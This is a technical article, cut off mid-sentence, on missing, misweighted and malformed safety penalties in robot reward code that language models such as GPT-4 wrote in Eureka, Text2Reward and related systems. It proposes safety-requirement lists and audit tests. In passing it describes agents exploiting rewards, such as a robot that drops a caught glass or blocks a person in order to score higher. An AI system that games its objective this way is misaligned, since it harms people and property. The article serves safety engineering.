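# Missing safety penalties in robot reward code written by language models

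## How a language model writes a robot's reward function

Many robots learn their movements in simulation, by trial and error. At every time step, a short program called the reward function scores what the robot has just done, and training adjusts the robot's controller to make the total score as high as possible. Specialists used to write this program, but since 2023 several research groups have used large language models to write it, turning a sentence such as "open the cabinet door" into working reward code. Such a sentence rarely mentions joint limits, contact force, speed or damage to nearby objects, so the generated code may contain no penalties related to them, or penalties too small to change what the robot learns.

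### Reinforcement learning in brief

Engineers call this kind of training reinforcement learning. The *state* is the situation at one moment, including the joint angles, the joint speeds and the cube's position on the table. An *action* is a command to the robot, such as a torque for each motor or a small displacement of the gripper. The *reward* is the number that the reward function computes from the state and action. The *policy* is the trained controller, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into actions. *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) defines the aim as maximising the expected sum of $R(s_t, a_t)$ over all the time steps $t$ of an attempt.

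A reward that pays out only on success teaches a beginner very little, because a robot that moves at random almost never opens a door. Designers therefore add credit for intermediate steps, such as getting closer to the handle or gripping it. The usual result is a weighted sum:

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots - \lambda c$$

The $r$ terms measure progress, and the weights $w$ set how much each one counts. The quantity $c$ measures something unwanted, and $\lambda$ sets how much it reduces the reward. When $c$ measures hazardous or damaging behaviour, $-\lambda c$ is a safety term.

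Suppose an arm has 100 time steps to bring a cube to a mark. It earns 1 for every step the cube is on the mark and loses $\lambda$ for every step a joint is beyond its limit. A fast policy keeps the cube on the mark for 80 steps but moves a joint past its limit for 10. A slower policy takes a longer path that stays within the limits, and keeps the cube on the mark for 70 steps. The fast policy scores $80 - 10\lambda$ and the slower one scores $70$, so the fast policy scores higher whenever $\lambda$ is below 1. With $\lambda = 0.1$ it scores 79, even though the code contains a joint-limit penalty. With $\lambda = 2$ it scores 60, and the slower policy scores higher.

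Setting the penalty weight $\lambda$ too high also causes problems. Early in training, the arm moves erratically. Suppose it spends 20 steps out of range and 5 on target. At $\lambda = 2$, that attempt earns $5 - 40 = -35$, while an arm that never moves earns 0, so training may well settle on not moving. These problems arise because the limit is part of the reward, where gains from speed can offset the penalty for breaking it. A constraint, which is a limit stated separately from the reward, doesn't allow this trade-off.

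Getting the terms and weights right is tedious even for experts. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which aims to automate this work, cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% called their own rewards sub-optimal.

### Eureka, step by step

Eureka starts from a task description and environment source code. The task description is taken where possible from the simulator's own documentation; for a simulated humanoid it is "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible". The environment source code is the part of the simulation program that defines which quantities a reward function can use. A script trims this code to the lines that compute the robot's observations and leaves out any existing reward. For the humanoid, the remaining lines include joint positions, the upper and lower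 limits of every joint, joint forces and force-sensor readings, so the prompt already contains inputs for several safety terms. But the prompt forbids any input that the environment class does not provide, so the language model cannot penalise contact force if the simulator does not expose it.

The instructions around these two texts are generic. They describe the model as a "reward engineer", call for a function that will help the agent learn the task, and include formatting tips. None of the prompts that Ma and colleagues published mentions safety, though a later system, DrEureka, adds a safety instruction.

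The language model writes 16 reward functions independently from this prompt. Some crash, but in every environment tested, at least one of the 16 ran. Eureka then trains a separate policy on each working function and measures the policy with a task score, which the paper calls fitness. The benchmark supplies that score as a line of code. For the humanoid, the score is the distance gained since the last step. For a robot arm at a cabinet, it is whether the door is open beyond a threshold. Eureka keeps only the reward function whose policy scores highest, so it can discard a function whose penalty slows the robot down.

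The next step is called reward reflection. Each generated function has to return its separate components along with the total. Eureka logs every component and the task score at checkpoints during training, then pastes these numbers into the next prompt beside the winning code, along with advice on revising it. If success stays near zero, the model should rewrite the whole function. It may rescale, rewrite or discard a component that barely changes during training, and it must scale down one that is much larger than the rest. The model then writes 16 new candidates. Only the latest winner and its statistics stay in the prompt, so the process loses anything an earlier candidate got right that the winner lacks.

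This advice is sensible for terms that measure progress, but it looks risky for safety terms. A joint-limit penalty that works perfectly stays at zero because the robot keeps away from its limits, and the advice treats an unchanging value as a reason to consider removing a term. If a penalty is large enough to dominate the other terms, the advice is to shrink it.

One run of Eureka goes through five such iterations. For each task, the researchers made five independent runs, producing up to 400 candidate reward functions. Each candidate gets one training run, and the final winner gets five. When the researchers fed back only the task score instead of reward reflection, the average normalised score on one of their two benchmarks fell by 28.6%.

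In 2023, Eureka used GPT-4 to write reward functions and outperformed expert-written rewards on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, across ten kinds of robot. That figure includes ties, because it counts the tasks where Eureka "exceeds or performs on par" with humans, which were all nine in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other. More importantly for safety, the comparison uses the task score, so a policy loses no points for straining the robot's joints as it reaches for a cabinet door.

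One small experiment suggests that the best-scoring reward is not always the one people want. To teach the humanoid to run, Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic statistics with a person's plain-language comments. They showed 20 students videos of the resulting policy and of the policy trained with the best ordinary Eureka reward. A large majority preferred the policy trained with human comments, although it ran a bit slower, and Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable. The experiment covered one task and recorded the students' preferences without measuring forces or joint angles.

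### Free-form code and fill-in-the-blank rewards

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) also has the language model write free-form code. Its prompt describes the environment as a compact set of Python classes prepared by an expert, instead of raw source code, and can include one example of a reward function for a similar task. The prompt is also more specific about what a reward should contain: the distance from gripper to object, the distance of the object from its goal, and "regularization of the robot's action", meaning a penalty on large commands. The reward can optionally include constraints on the object or the robot that the task instruction implies. The action penalty is the closest thing to a safety term in any of the three original prompts, but it falls short of one because a small command can still push a joint past its limit or press a gripper into a table.

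After training, a person can watch a video of the robot and comment in ordinary language, and the model revises the code. In the paper's example, a robot told to open a cabinet may pull the handle or the edge of the door. Both count as success, but pulling the edge is more likely to damage the furniture and the robot, so the user replies "use the door handles". This feedback adds the missing requirement to the reward only if the harm is visible on video and the viewer objects to it. A viewer may not be able to see, for example, that a motor is close to its torque limit.

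Text2Reward's code trained policies about as well as expert-written rewards did, or better, on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. Two of the skills, picking up a cube and stacking one cube on another, also worked on a real robot arm.

Language to Rewards gives the language model a much smaller job. Yu and colleagues wrote a set of reward terms beforehand, each of which measures the gap between some quantity and a target. One call to GPT-4 turns the user's request into a structured description of the motion. Another turns the description into function calls that set the targets, and the model can switch a term off by setting its weight to zero. For "turn on the faucet", the generated program sets targets for the palm to be close to the handle and the faucet joint to be open, then runs for two seconds. Instead of training a policy, the system uses model predictive control, in which a planner works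 out a short sequence of actions in simulation, the robot carries out the current one, and the planner starts again from the new state. Language to Rewards reports that the system handled 90% of 17 simulated tasks, against 50% for a baseline that could only combine ready-made movement skills.

When the model must choose reward terms from a menu, responsibility for safety terms shifts to whoever wrote the menu. Under the prompt's rules, the model cannot invent functions, so it cannot add a penalty that the menu lacks. The menu for the simulated four-legged robot has eleven terms, covering torso position, angles, speeds and foot placement, and the menu for the simulated hand has five. No term in either menu penalises excessive force or a joint near its limit.

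In simulation, the planner found movements that the real robot could not perform. Yu and colleagues saw this and wrote another reward term themselves as a general fix. It penalises gripper speed and joint speed above fixed thresholds, and it also discourages fast motion of the object.

Free-form code outperformed Language to Rewards in both comparisons. Ma and colleagues built their version of Language to Rewards partly from components of the human-written rewards, and it still lagged well behind Eureka on complex robots. Xie and colleagues found that their adaptation worked on only two tasks of one benchmark. Both groups were testing a competitor to their own system and had to rebuild it for a setting it was not designed for, so the size of the gap is somewhat uncertain. An advantage for free-form code is plausible, though, because choosing from a menu of reward terms limits what the language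 model can express as well as what it can get wrong.

### The language models behind these systems

All three systems used GPT-4, a general-purpose model with no special training for robotics. Two years later, Heng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution*, still used gpt-4-0314, the same version as Eureka and Text2Reward, with five iterations of 16 samples to keep the comparison with Eureka fair. The method does not depend on one model, though. When Ma and colleagues used the weaker GPT-3.5 instead, performance dropped but still matched or exceeded the human level on most tasks of the simpler benchmark.

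The prompts have also changed little. *RF-Agent* (2026), which organises the search for a reward as a tree, uses Eureka's system prompt word for word. *MLREF* (2026), which reuses modules of reward code, keeps the same wording but adds permission to reason before answering, which suits current reasoning models. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) has the model write a "progress function", and its prompt begins with almost the same sentence as Text2Reward's. None of these opening instructions mentions safety. A 2026 model may be more likely than GPT-4 to add sensible penalties without being asked, but we can't tell from the 2023 results.

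### Absent, misweighted and malformed terms

Three different faults can leave a robot without an effective safety term, and published examples of generated code illustrate each of them.

The plainest is omission: a requirement applies to the task and no term in the code covers it. One of Text2Reward's functions for lifting a cube comes down to this line, with names simplified:

```python
reward = reaching_reward + grasp_reward + lifting_reward
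```

This code has no penalty for anything the arm does on the way to the cube. The expert-written reward for the same task has no such penalty either, so imitating experts would not prevent the omission. For the closely related task of moving a cube to a goal position, the same method produced code that does penalise large actions, so whether the penalty appears seems to be partly chance.

Misweighting means that the term is there but is too weak to change behaviour, or so strong that the robot never learns the task. Another Text2Reward function for lifting the cube contains this line:

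```python
reward -= 0.01 * np.linalg.norm(action)
```

According to a comment above the penalty line, the robot should not take very big actions. An action consists of seven numbers between −1 and 1, so the penalty cannot exceed about 0.026 per time step. Holding the cube adds 0.2 to the reward per time step. Gripping the cube one step sooner therefore offsets the penalty for more than seven steps of the largest commands the arm can receive. The penalty may still be adequate if violent movement doesn't save the robot time, but it is not possible to tell from the code whether it does.

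A term can also have the wrong form, so that no weight would make it work. Ma and colleagues use the following penalty on an object's spinning speed in a figure that shows how flexibly Eureka edits its rewards (variable names shortened):

```python
penalty = torch.where(speed > 0.5, torch.exp(-5.0 * (speed - 0.5)), 0.0)
```

The total reward subtracts 0.2 times this quantity. The resulting penalty is 0.19 at a speed of 0.51, just above the threshold, but falls to 0.016 at 1.0 and about 0.0001 at 2.0. Once the object is over the limit, spinning it faster therefore reduces the penalty. A larger weight only raises the penalty near the threshold. Penalizing the excess itself, `speed - 0.5`, would make the penalty grow with the violation. This fault could easily go unnoticed during reward reflection, because the logged penalty is close to zero both when the object turns slowly and when it turns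 very fast.

### Tasks that nobody reads

An engineer who reads the spinning penalty line by line has a fair chance of catching the mistake, but automation removes such checks. Eureka's full procedure can produce 11,600 candidates over its 29 tasks, more than anyone is going to study. In Text2Reward's feedback experiments, the person commenting saw the video and the learning curve but not the code. Text2Reward also allows generated functions to be added to the library of examples for later prompts, so the omission of a safety term can be copied into later rewards.

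When a task has no definition of success, Heng and colleagues' system has a language model write one from the user's description. The system first expands the description with a template that covers the robots and objects involved, the goal state, the starting conditions and what may follow once the goal is reached. The template has no entry for force, speed or things the robot should leave alone. Ordinarily an expert writes the success criterion, which at least adds a separate person's view of the task. In this system, the reward and the test of the reward both come from the same description, so a requirement missing from it is likely to be missing from both, and the policy can earn a perfect score while breaking the cabinet.

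*Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot-learning methods, reports that researchers now also apply the same method to the training environment. A system that proposes its own tasks and writes its own environments could go from idea to trained policy without anyone asking what the robot must not do. It is unknown how often this already leads to unsafe policies, because the headline results of all these systems measure task successes, not missing penalties. An engineer working on a single robot may notice a bent gripper and go back to the code, but when a system produces hundreds of skills, the first person to notice a problem may be whoever runs one of them on hardware.

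## Listing the safety requirements a task description leaves out

An engineer can spot a missing term in generated code only by knowing which terms should be there. The omission started in the task description, so the engineer needs a separate list of requirements. A good place to start is a reward function that specialists wrote for a robot that had to work outside the simulator.

### Two rewards written for real robots

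Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, extended Eureka to policies that run on hardware, and compared their results with two existing human-written rewards. One of these trains the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot with twelve joints, to move at a chosen speed. It is the sum of twelve terms:

| Term | Contribution to the reward | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | $0.02\,\exp(-(v_x - v_x^t)^2/0.25)$ | the task |
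| Turning speed | $0.01\,\exp(-(\omega_z - \omega_z^t)^2/0.25)$ | the task |
| Foot air time | $0.02\,\sum t_{air}$, paid on landing | proper steps instead of shuffling |
| Vertical speed | $-0.04\,v_z^2$ | no bouncing |
| Roll and pitch speed | $-0.001\,\lvert\omega_{xy}\rvert^2$ | a steady torso |
| Body height | $-0.6\,(p_z - p_z^t)^2$ | no crouching or rearing up |
| Body tilt | $-0.1\,\lvert g_{xy}\rvert^2$ | no tipping over |
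| Collision | $-0.02$ during a collision | the robot's body and whatever it hits |
| Joint limit | $-0.2\,(\max(0, j_l - j) + \max(0, j - j_h))$ | the mechanical end stops |
| Torque | $-2\times10^{-6}\,\lvert\tau\rvert^2$ | the motors, against overheating |
| Joint acceleration | $-5\times10^{-9}\,\lvert\ddot{j}\rvert^2$ | the gears, against jolts |
| Action rate | $-2\times10^{-4}\,\lvert a_t - a_{t-1}\rvert^2$ | the motors, against jittery commands |

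The superscript $t$ marks a target value, and $j$ is a joint angle with lower and upper limits $j_l$ and $j_h$. The symbol $g_{xy}$ stands for the part of gravity that pulls sideways on the torso, and it is zero when the robot is level. Only the top three terms reward movement. The next four keep the robot from falling, and the last five mostly protect its hardware.

The other reward trains the LEAP hand, a robot hand with 16 joints, to turn a cube in its palm. It adds 1.25 times the cube's turning speed and subtracts 0.3 times the cube's linear speed, 0.1 times the distance of the fingers from their starting pose, 0.1 times the sum of the squared torques, the work done by the motors, and 10 if the cube falls below a set height. The turning term stops growing at 0.25 radians per second. This cap removes the incentive to turn the cube faster without subtracting anything, so a checker who looks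 only for minus signs would miss it.

Torque and work measure different things. A finger that squeezes the cube without moving does no mechanical work, but its motor still draws current and heats up, which the squared torque captures. Work is force multiplied by movement, so it grows when the fingers move quickly under load.

### Sorting the requirements

Sorting these terms by hazard makes the list usable for robots other than the two they fit as written. *Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics* (Khan, Andrev and colleagues, 2025) separates joint limits, which the manufacturer sets, from limits that come from the task, such as obstacles and other robots. The following table divides these limits further.

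| Requirement | Usual penalty, before weighting | What the simulator must provide | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | $\max(0, j_l - j) + \max(0, j - j_h)$ | joint angles and their limits (`dof_pos`, `dof_pos_limits`) | robot data sheet |
| Joint speed | $\max(0, \lvert\dot{j}\rvert - \dot{j}_{max})$ | joint speeds | data sheet, or a lower limit for the task |
| Torque and motor heating | $\sum_i \tau_i^2$ | joint torques (`torques`) | continuous and peak torque on the data sheet |
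| Contact force | $\max(0, F - F_{max})$ | contact force on each part of the robot | the object's strength; for people, ISO 10218-2 |
| Speed near people | $\max(0, d_{safe} - d)$ | distance to the nearest person; robot speed | ISO 10218-2 |
| Smoothness | $\lvert a_t - a_{t-1}\rvert^2$ | current and previous command (`actions`, `last_actions`) | trials on the robot |
| Collateral disturbance | $\sum_k \max(0, \lvert x_k - x_k^{base}\rvert - \epsilon)$ | position of every object $k$ nearby | judgement about the scene |

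The names in code type come from DrEureka's four-legged robot environments. If a simulator lacks one of these quantities, someone has to add it to the environment first.

**Joint limits** are the easiest requirement to list. Khan and colleagues note that exceeding the manufacturer's limits leaves the robot inoperative. If the simulator stops a joint at its limit, a penalty for exceeding that limit stays at zero even when the policy drives the joint hard into its end stop. The penalty should therefore start slightly inside the permitted range. A speed limit taken from the data sheet protects the motor but not necessarily anything in the limb's path. In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) trained a robot with six telescopic legs to stand up and limited its hip joints to 2.0 radians per second to prevent dangerous leg swings.

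The list needs two numbers for **torque**, one for heating over time and one for peaks. Heat in a motor rises roughly with the square of the torque, so the usual penalty on squared torque is a fair measure of heating but a poor measure of peaks. For example, a motor that delivers 10 newton-metres all the time has the same average squared torque as one that delivers 20 for a quarter of the time, but only the second exceeds a peak limit of 15 newton-metres. In one DrEureka environment, the torque reading comes from a black-box model, so an engineer should also check its scale before comparing it with a data sheet.

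**Smoothness** matters because a jump in the policy's output causes a jump in motor torque. The Go1's policy outputs target joint angles, and a low-level controller computes most of the torque by multiplying the gap between the target and actual angles by 20. If the target jumps by 0.5 radians between two time steps, the commanded torque increases by about 10 newton-metres. Data sheets don't usually give a limit for such jumps, and the commands are in units specific to each controller, so the limit has to be found through trials.

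### Contact force and speed near people

The Go1's reward gives the same collision penalty for a light touch as for a hard blow. That is reasonable when no contact is acceptable. Ishihara and colleagues, for example, set the permitted probability of the robot's body hitting the floor to zero. But a gripper has to touch things, so its safety requirement needs a force limit in newtons. A simple squeeze test can supply the limit for an object, while the limits for people come from industrial safety standards, which changed recently.

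The familiar reference is ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016). ISO still listed it as published in June 2026, but had given it the status "to be revised" a year earlier. ISO's project for a successor, titled *Robotics*, had reached the stage that means abandonment by February 2025. Most of the requirements are now in *Robotics — Safety requirements* (ISO 10218-2, 2025), so a list drawn up today should cite that standard. Its Annex L covers the distance a robot must keep from people and is binding on anyone who claims compliance. Annex M gives limits for contact and is only informative.

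DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists the limits that ISO/TS 15066 adopted. When a robot clamps part of a person's body, the force limit is 65 newtons on the face, 110 on the abdomen, 140 on the chest or hands, and 220 on the thighs. In a free impact, from which the person can recoil, the guide allows twice these values, except on the head. An engineer should compare the numbers with Annex M before using them.

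The guide's limits are less reliable than they seem. It also limits pressure, based on tests of when 100 volunteers began to feel pain. The force limits come from a review of 180 published sources and aim to prevent even minor injury, which is a different threshold from pain. In *From Head to Toe*, Behrens and Elkmann (2019) presented preliminary tests at the Fraunhofer Institute in which blunt clamping began to hurt at around 60 newtons on the breastbone. A robot that stays under the chest limit of 140 newtons can evidently still hurt someone.

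Comparing a simulated force with these limits is also difficult, because the result depends heavily on how stiff the simulated object is. DGUV's test procedure replaces the person with a spring of 75 newtons per millimetre for a hand and 25 for a chest. This allows a rough conversion from force to speed. A mass $m$ that hits a spring of stiffness $k$ at speed $v$ produces a peak force of

$$F = v\sqrt{km}$$

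An arm with an effective moving mass of 4 kilograms reaches the impact limit of 280 newtons at about 0.5 metres per second against a hand and 0.9 metres per second against a chest. The calculation leaves out padding and any further push from the motors. A sharp-edged gripper would have to move more slowly because it concentrates the force on a small area.

A speed requirement near people can also mean that the robot must stop before any contact. According to the definitions in ISO/TS 15066, as reproduced by the Italian site Certifico, the protective separation distance $d_{safe}$ is the shortest permissible distance between a hazardous moving part and any person. It must cover the distance that both travel before the robot stops. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards an arm that is approaching at 1 metre per second, and the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 to brake.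 The person covers 0.64 metres and the arm about 0.25, so $d_{safe}$ is 0.89 metres plus a margin for sensor error. A simulation without a person in it has no actual distance $d$ to compare with $d_{safe}$.

ISO's 2025 standard assumes that the people nearby are working adults, and it excludes service robots, consumer products and places open to the public. A robot that opens kitchen cabinets is outside its scope, so a designer who borrows its limits should allow for children and frail people. Under DGUV's procedure, testers must ignore any limit on force or speed that is not a designated safety function, or else assume the worst case. A contact-force term in the reward can teach a policy to press gently, but it doesn't count towards compliance because a learned policy is not a safety function.

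### Collateral disturbance: reaching past a glass

Joint torque has a value at every time step, but no sensor measures unwanted change to the surroundings. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, describes a side effect as a disruption that the robot's objective does not require. Breaking a vase while carrying boxes is a side effect, since the robot could have gone around it, but breaking eggs for an omelette is not. A general ban on changing things therefore won't work, because the same event can be damage in one task and necessary in another.

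*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) splits any side-effect penalty into a baseline, which is the state of the world used for comparison, and a measure of how far the actual state deviates from it. Both choices matter in an ordinary task, such as a robot arm fetching a cup from behind a glass of water when the shortest path runs through the glass.

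The obvious baseline is the starting state, where the reward code penalises the arm if the glass is not where it was at the start. This works as long as nothing else moves. If a person picks up the glass to drink, the penalty rises even though the robot didn't move it, and the policy could score higher by blocking the person's hand. Krakovna and colleagues warn about this kind of incentive to interfere with others.

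Comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the robot removes its incentive to stop a person from drinking. A simulator can run a second copy of the scene in which the arm stays idle. The person drinks in both copies, so the robot isn't penalized for the drinking. This comparison causes a different problem if the task is to catch a glass that is sliding off the table. The glass breaks in the idle copy, so after collecting its reward for the catch, the robot can drop the glass to make the two copies match again. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a post from DeepMind's safety researchers, reports this behaviour with a vase on a conveyor belt, for a version of the penalty that counted improvements as well as losses.

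The post's preferred baseline is stepwise inaction, which compares the robot's action at each time step with doing nothing from that point on. Once the robot has caught the glass, the intact glass is part of the baseline, so dropping it counts as damage. But the comparison can miss delayed effects. If the arm pushes the glass halfway over the edge, the glass is still whole at the next time step. To detect the damage, the simulator has to run both the action and doing nothing forward until the glass falls in one of them.

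"Doing nothing" also needs a definition. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that the inaction baseline assumes that a do-nothing action exists. For a robot arm, holding position is better than applying zero torque, which would let the arm drop onto the table. For a robot in mid-stride, neither is harmless. Slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019) list as an open question the similar case of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing causes a crash.

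The deviation measure decides how bad a given change is. Distance is too crude, since a glass that has moved 10 centimetres may be upright or in pieces. Relative reachability instead measures which states the robot can still bring about. If $R(s; x)$ is how easily the robot can get from state $s$ to state $x$, the penalty is the average loss compared with the baseline state $b$:

$$d(s, b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \max(0,\; R(b; x) - R(s; x))$$

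In a simple example, the glass can be in place, shifted, or broken. A state's reachability is 1 if it is the current state, 0 if it is impossible to reach, and otherwise falls by 1% for every time step needed to reach it. If moving or breaking the glass takes five steps, the shifted and broken states each start with a reachability of about 0.95. Once the glass is shifted, its original position is five steps away, which gives a penalty of $(1 - 0.95)/3$, or about 0.016. Once it is broken, the robot can restore neither of the other two states, so the penalty is $(1 + 0.95)/3 = 0.65$. The penalty for breaking the glass is about 40 times the penalty for shifting it, and there is no penalty for going around it. This method doesn't require anyone to specify that glasses are fragile, but the simulator has to model them breaking.

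Attainable utility preservation replaces the states with a set of other goals the robot might have been given:

$$d(s, a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \text{hold still})\rvert$$

Here $Q_i$ is the total reward the robot could still collect for goal $i$ after taking the action. If one goal is to put the glass in the dishwasher, breaking the glass reduces that goal's $Q_i$ to zero. The list of goals is much shorter than a list of all possible states, but someone has to choose it, and if no goal depends on the glass, the glass may be unprotected. Because of the absolute value, the formula also penalises gains. Gripping the cup makes every goal that involves the cup easier, so the robot is penalised for doing part of its own task.

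The evidence for these methods comes from very small simulated environments. *Avoiding side effects by considering future tasks*, a later companion to *Penalizing side effects*, tested its approach in gridworlds, where an agent moves between squares. An arm with continuous joint angles has far too many states to add up. For the cup and glass, an engineer can instead write a small penalty for any object that moves more than a centimetre from its starting position and a much larger one for any object that tips over. This simpler version loses little in a simulated scene where only the robot moves, because the starting state and the inaction baseline are the same. The simulation has to include the glass in varying positions, and the policy has to be able to sense it. DrEureka's cube-turning policy receives only joint angles, so no penalty could teach it to avoid a glass whose position changes.

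### Gaps in the reference rewards

Both human-written rewards omit items on the full list. The hand's reward has no term for joint limits, collisions or action rate. The Go1's reward has those terms but none for work. Neither limits joint speed directly, measures contact force in newtons, or includes a person or a bystander's glass. Each was written for a particular problem on a particular robot, and some of these omissions are sensible there. For example, the hand's penalty for leaving the starting pose also tends to keep its fingers away from their joint limits.

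Other protections may also sit outside the reward. The Go1's controller cuts the power when the motors are in danger. In two of DrEureka's experiments, the language model received poor guidance on how widely to vary the simulated physics. Of the 16 resulting policies, 15 moved jerkily and dangerously and often triggered this cut-off, even though their reward included joint-limit and smoothness terms. A robot that uses the Go1's reward but has no such cut-off therefore lacks part of the Go1's protection.

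Rewards from simulation-only benchmarks are even weaker references. Ma and colleagues observe that over-exerting the motors often raises the score in simulation. Simulated motors never burn out, so benchmark designers have little reason to add a torque penalty. Before using a reward as a reference, an engineer should find out whether a policy trained with it has ever run on a real robot.

Even a good list of safety requirements can become incomplete when the scene changes. In *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of moving a liquid near electronic devices, a hazard the instruction may not mention. Their planner selects rules from a library based on the task and a picture of the scene. It can also add new rules, because they expect any fixed set to miss something. If a robot is reaching past a glass, putting a laptop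 on the same table makes a spill much more expensive, but a reward written for a table without the laptop has no term for that damage.

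## Checking generated code for missing safety terms

An engineer with a list of safety requirements can check a generated reward function mostly by looking for each term in the code. Judging a prompt or a language model is harder because the same prompt yields different code each time, so one good function is weak evidence that the next will be good. Published examples are useful for learning to read such code, but they don't reliably show how often safety terms are missing.

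### What published rewards contain

For DrEureka, Ma and colleagues also ran ordinary Eureka on the Go1, the four-legged robot whose human-written reward has twelve terms. The prompt contained the environment's source code and a single request, to make the robot run forward at exactly 2.0 metres per second. The winning reward has three terms:

$$R = e^{-(v_x - v_x^t)^2/2} - 0.25\,\lvert a_t - a_{t-1}\rvert - 0.25\,\lVert\omega\rVert$$

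The last term penalises rotation of the torso about any axis. Five of the twelve human-written terms protect the robot's hardware, but GPT-4's code has a counterpart for only one of them, the penalty on abrupt changes of command. It has no penalties for joint limits, torque, joint acceleration or collisions. Its penalty on abrupt changes is stronger than the human-written one, subtracting a quarter of the maximum speed reward for a command change of size 1, compared with 1%.

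The table below lists the safety terms in this reward and in twelve others that language models wrote without a safety instruction. Eleven of the thirteen come from Eureka or DrEureka, and GPT-4o wrote the other two in a single attempt each. Each number is a count of reward functions.

| Robot and task | Functions | Joint limits | Torque or command size | Smoothness | Related terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
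| Go1: run at 2 m/s | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | torso rotation |
| Humanoid: run fast | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | torso height, in both |
| Robot hand: turn an object | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | object's spin, in two |
| Robot arm: open a cabinet | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Two hands: push blocks, pour, catch | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Robot arm: pick and place (GPT-4o) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Robot arm: slide an object (GPT-4o) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | none |
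| Total | 13 | 0 | 2 | 1 | |

Seven of the thirteen contain only task terms. None covers joint limits, although all of these robots have them, and none penalises joint speed, contact force, closeness to people or damage to nearby objects. Some of these gaps are reasonable, for example where the simulated scene contains no people.

Reading these counts as rates would be a mistake. In the Eureka paper, Ma and colleagues chose several of the examples to illustrate reward reflection, and others because they correlate negatively with the human-written rewards. Choosing examples this way could easily favour unusual ones. The pouring and catching rewards are revisions of human-written code that already lacked safety terms.

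The cabinet reward is the most worrying of the set. At every time step it adds $e^{20x}$, where $x$ is how far the drawer is open in metres. This term is about 2,400 at 0.39 metres, where the task counts as solved, and grows by another 22% with every further centimetre. The two terms for reaching and gripping the handle never exceed 1 each. A policy therefore gets more reward by yanking the drawer open as fast as it can and holding it against its end stop, and no other term discourages this. The function scored 11.98 on a scale where the human-written reward scores 1.

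The two GPT-4o rewards are much simpler. Both are for a simulated Fetch arm, and both depend on the distance $d$ between the object and its goal. For picking up an object and placing it:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d < 0.05 \\ -d & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For sliding an object to a target:

$$r = -d - 0.01\,\lVert a\rVert$$

The pick-and-place reward has no safety term. The sliding reward penalises the size of the command, but the arm's command is four numbers between −1 and 1, so the penalty is at most 0.02, which affects the reward as much as 2 centimetres of distance.

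The table leaves out Text2Reward because its prompt does suggest penalising large commands. Its two cube-lifting functions show that the generated code can still omit the penalty.

### Penalties that are there in name only

One published Eureka reward does much better. In the experiment where a person's comments replaced the automatic statistics, GPT-4's first reward for the running humanoid already penalised energy use, joints at their limits and falling. The joint-limit penalty looks like this, with names shortened:

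```python
cost = scale * torch.sum(obs_buf[:, 12:32] > 0.99, dim=-1)
```

The code penalizes joints for nearing their limits, but the penalty covers only 20 of the humanoid's 42 limits, which a quick reader would miss. The humanoid has 21 joints, whose angles occupy positions 12 to 32 of the observation array. The code selects them with the Python range `12:32`, which stops at 31 and leaves out the last joint. The simulator also rescales each angle so that −1 is the lower limit and 1 the upper, and the code only tests for values near 1, so it ignores every lower limit.

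The second version added a penalty for having both feet off the ground, computed from positions 54 and 55 of the same array. By a count through the observation code that Ma and colleagues published, those positions hold the force readings of the first two joints, not foot contacts. The penalty applies only when a reading is exactly zero, which probably almost never happens.

Later versions replace the whole reward for a time step with −1 when the torso is too low or turns too fast. This removes the joint-limit penalty, so when a robot is already turning too fast, its reward is no lower if it also drives a joint into its stop.

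Terms can also disappear during revision. The third version penalised a low torso, and the fourth dropped that penalty although nobody had asked to remove it. The person giving feedback noticed and asked for it back. In an automatic run, only the statistics could have revealed the change, and they list only the current function's components.

People make similar mistakes. The human-written reward for pushing blocks with two hands computes a variable called `action_penalty` from the squared commands but never adds it to the total. An auditor has to start at the value the function returns and work backwards, because a search for the word "penalty" would find this variable even though it doesn't affect the reward.

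Minus signs are not a reliable way to find safety terms. One of the hand rewards subtracts 0.5 when any fingertip is too far from the object, but this penalty only helps the hand learn its task and has no safety purpose. A reward that GPT-4 wrote for the Go1 when given a safety instruction has no minus sign in its total. Instead, it multiplies the other terms by a factor that falls to zero when any joint is out of range.

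A mechanical test catches most of these faults without training a policy. The engineer calls the reward function twice with inputs that are identical except that one joint is inside its limit in the first call and outside it in the second. If the total reward doesn't change, the function has no working joint-limit term, even if its comments describe one. The engineer should repeat the test for each joint, at both ends of its range, and in unusual states such as a low torso, where another line may overwrite the penalty.

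### Rewards built from a menu

With Language to Rewards, the place to look for omissions is the menu of human-written terms, because the language model cannot add to it.

When Ma and colleagues rebuilt Language to Rewards for their comparison, they published their version of the menu of reward terms for each task. The menu for the running humanoid has three terms, for torso height, torso speed and direction. The one for the robot arm at the cabinet also has three, two for the distance of the hand and one for how far the drawer is open. The two-handed tasks have terms for bringing two things together, moving them apart and aligning them. None of the menus includes a term for joint limits, torque, contact force or smoothness.

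A few of the terms look as though they could serve as safety terms. The humanoid's speed term is

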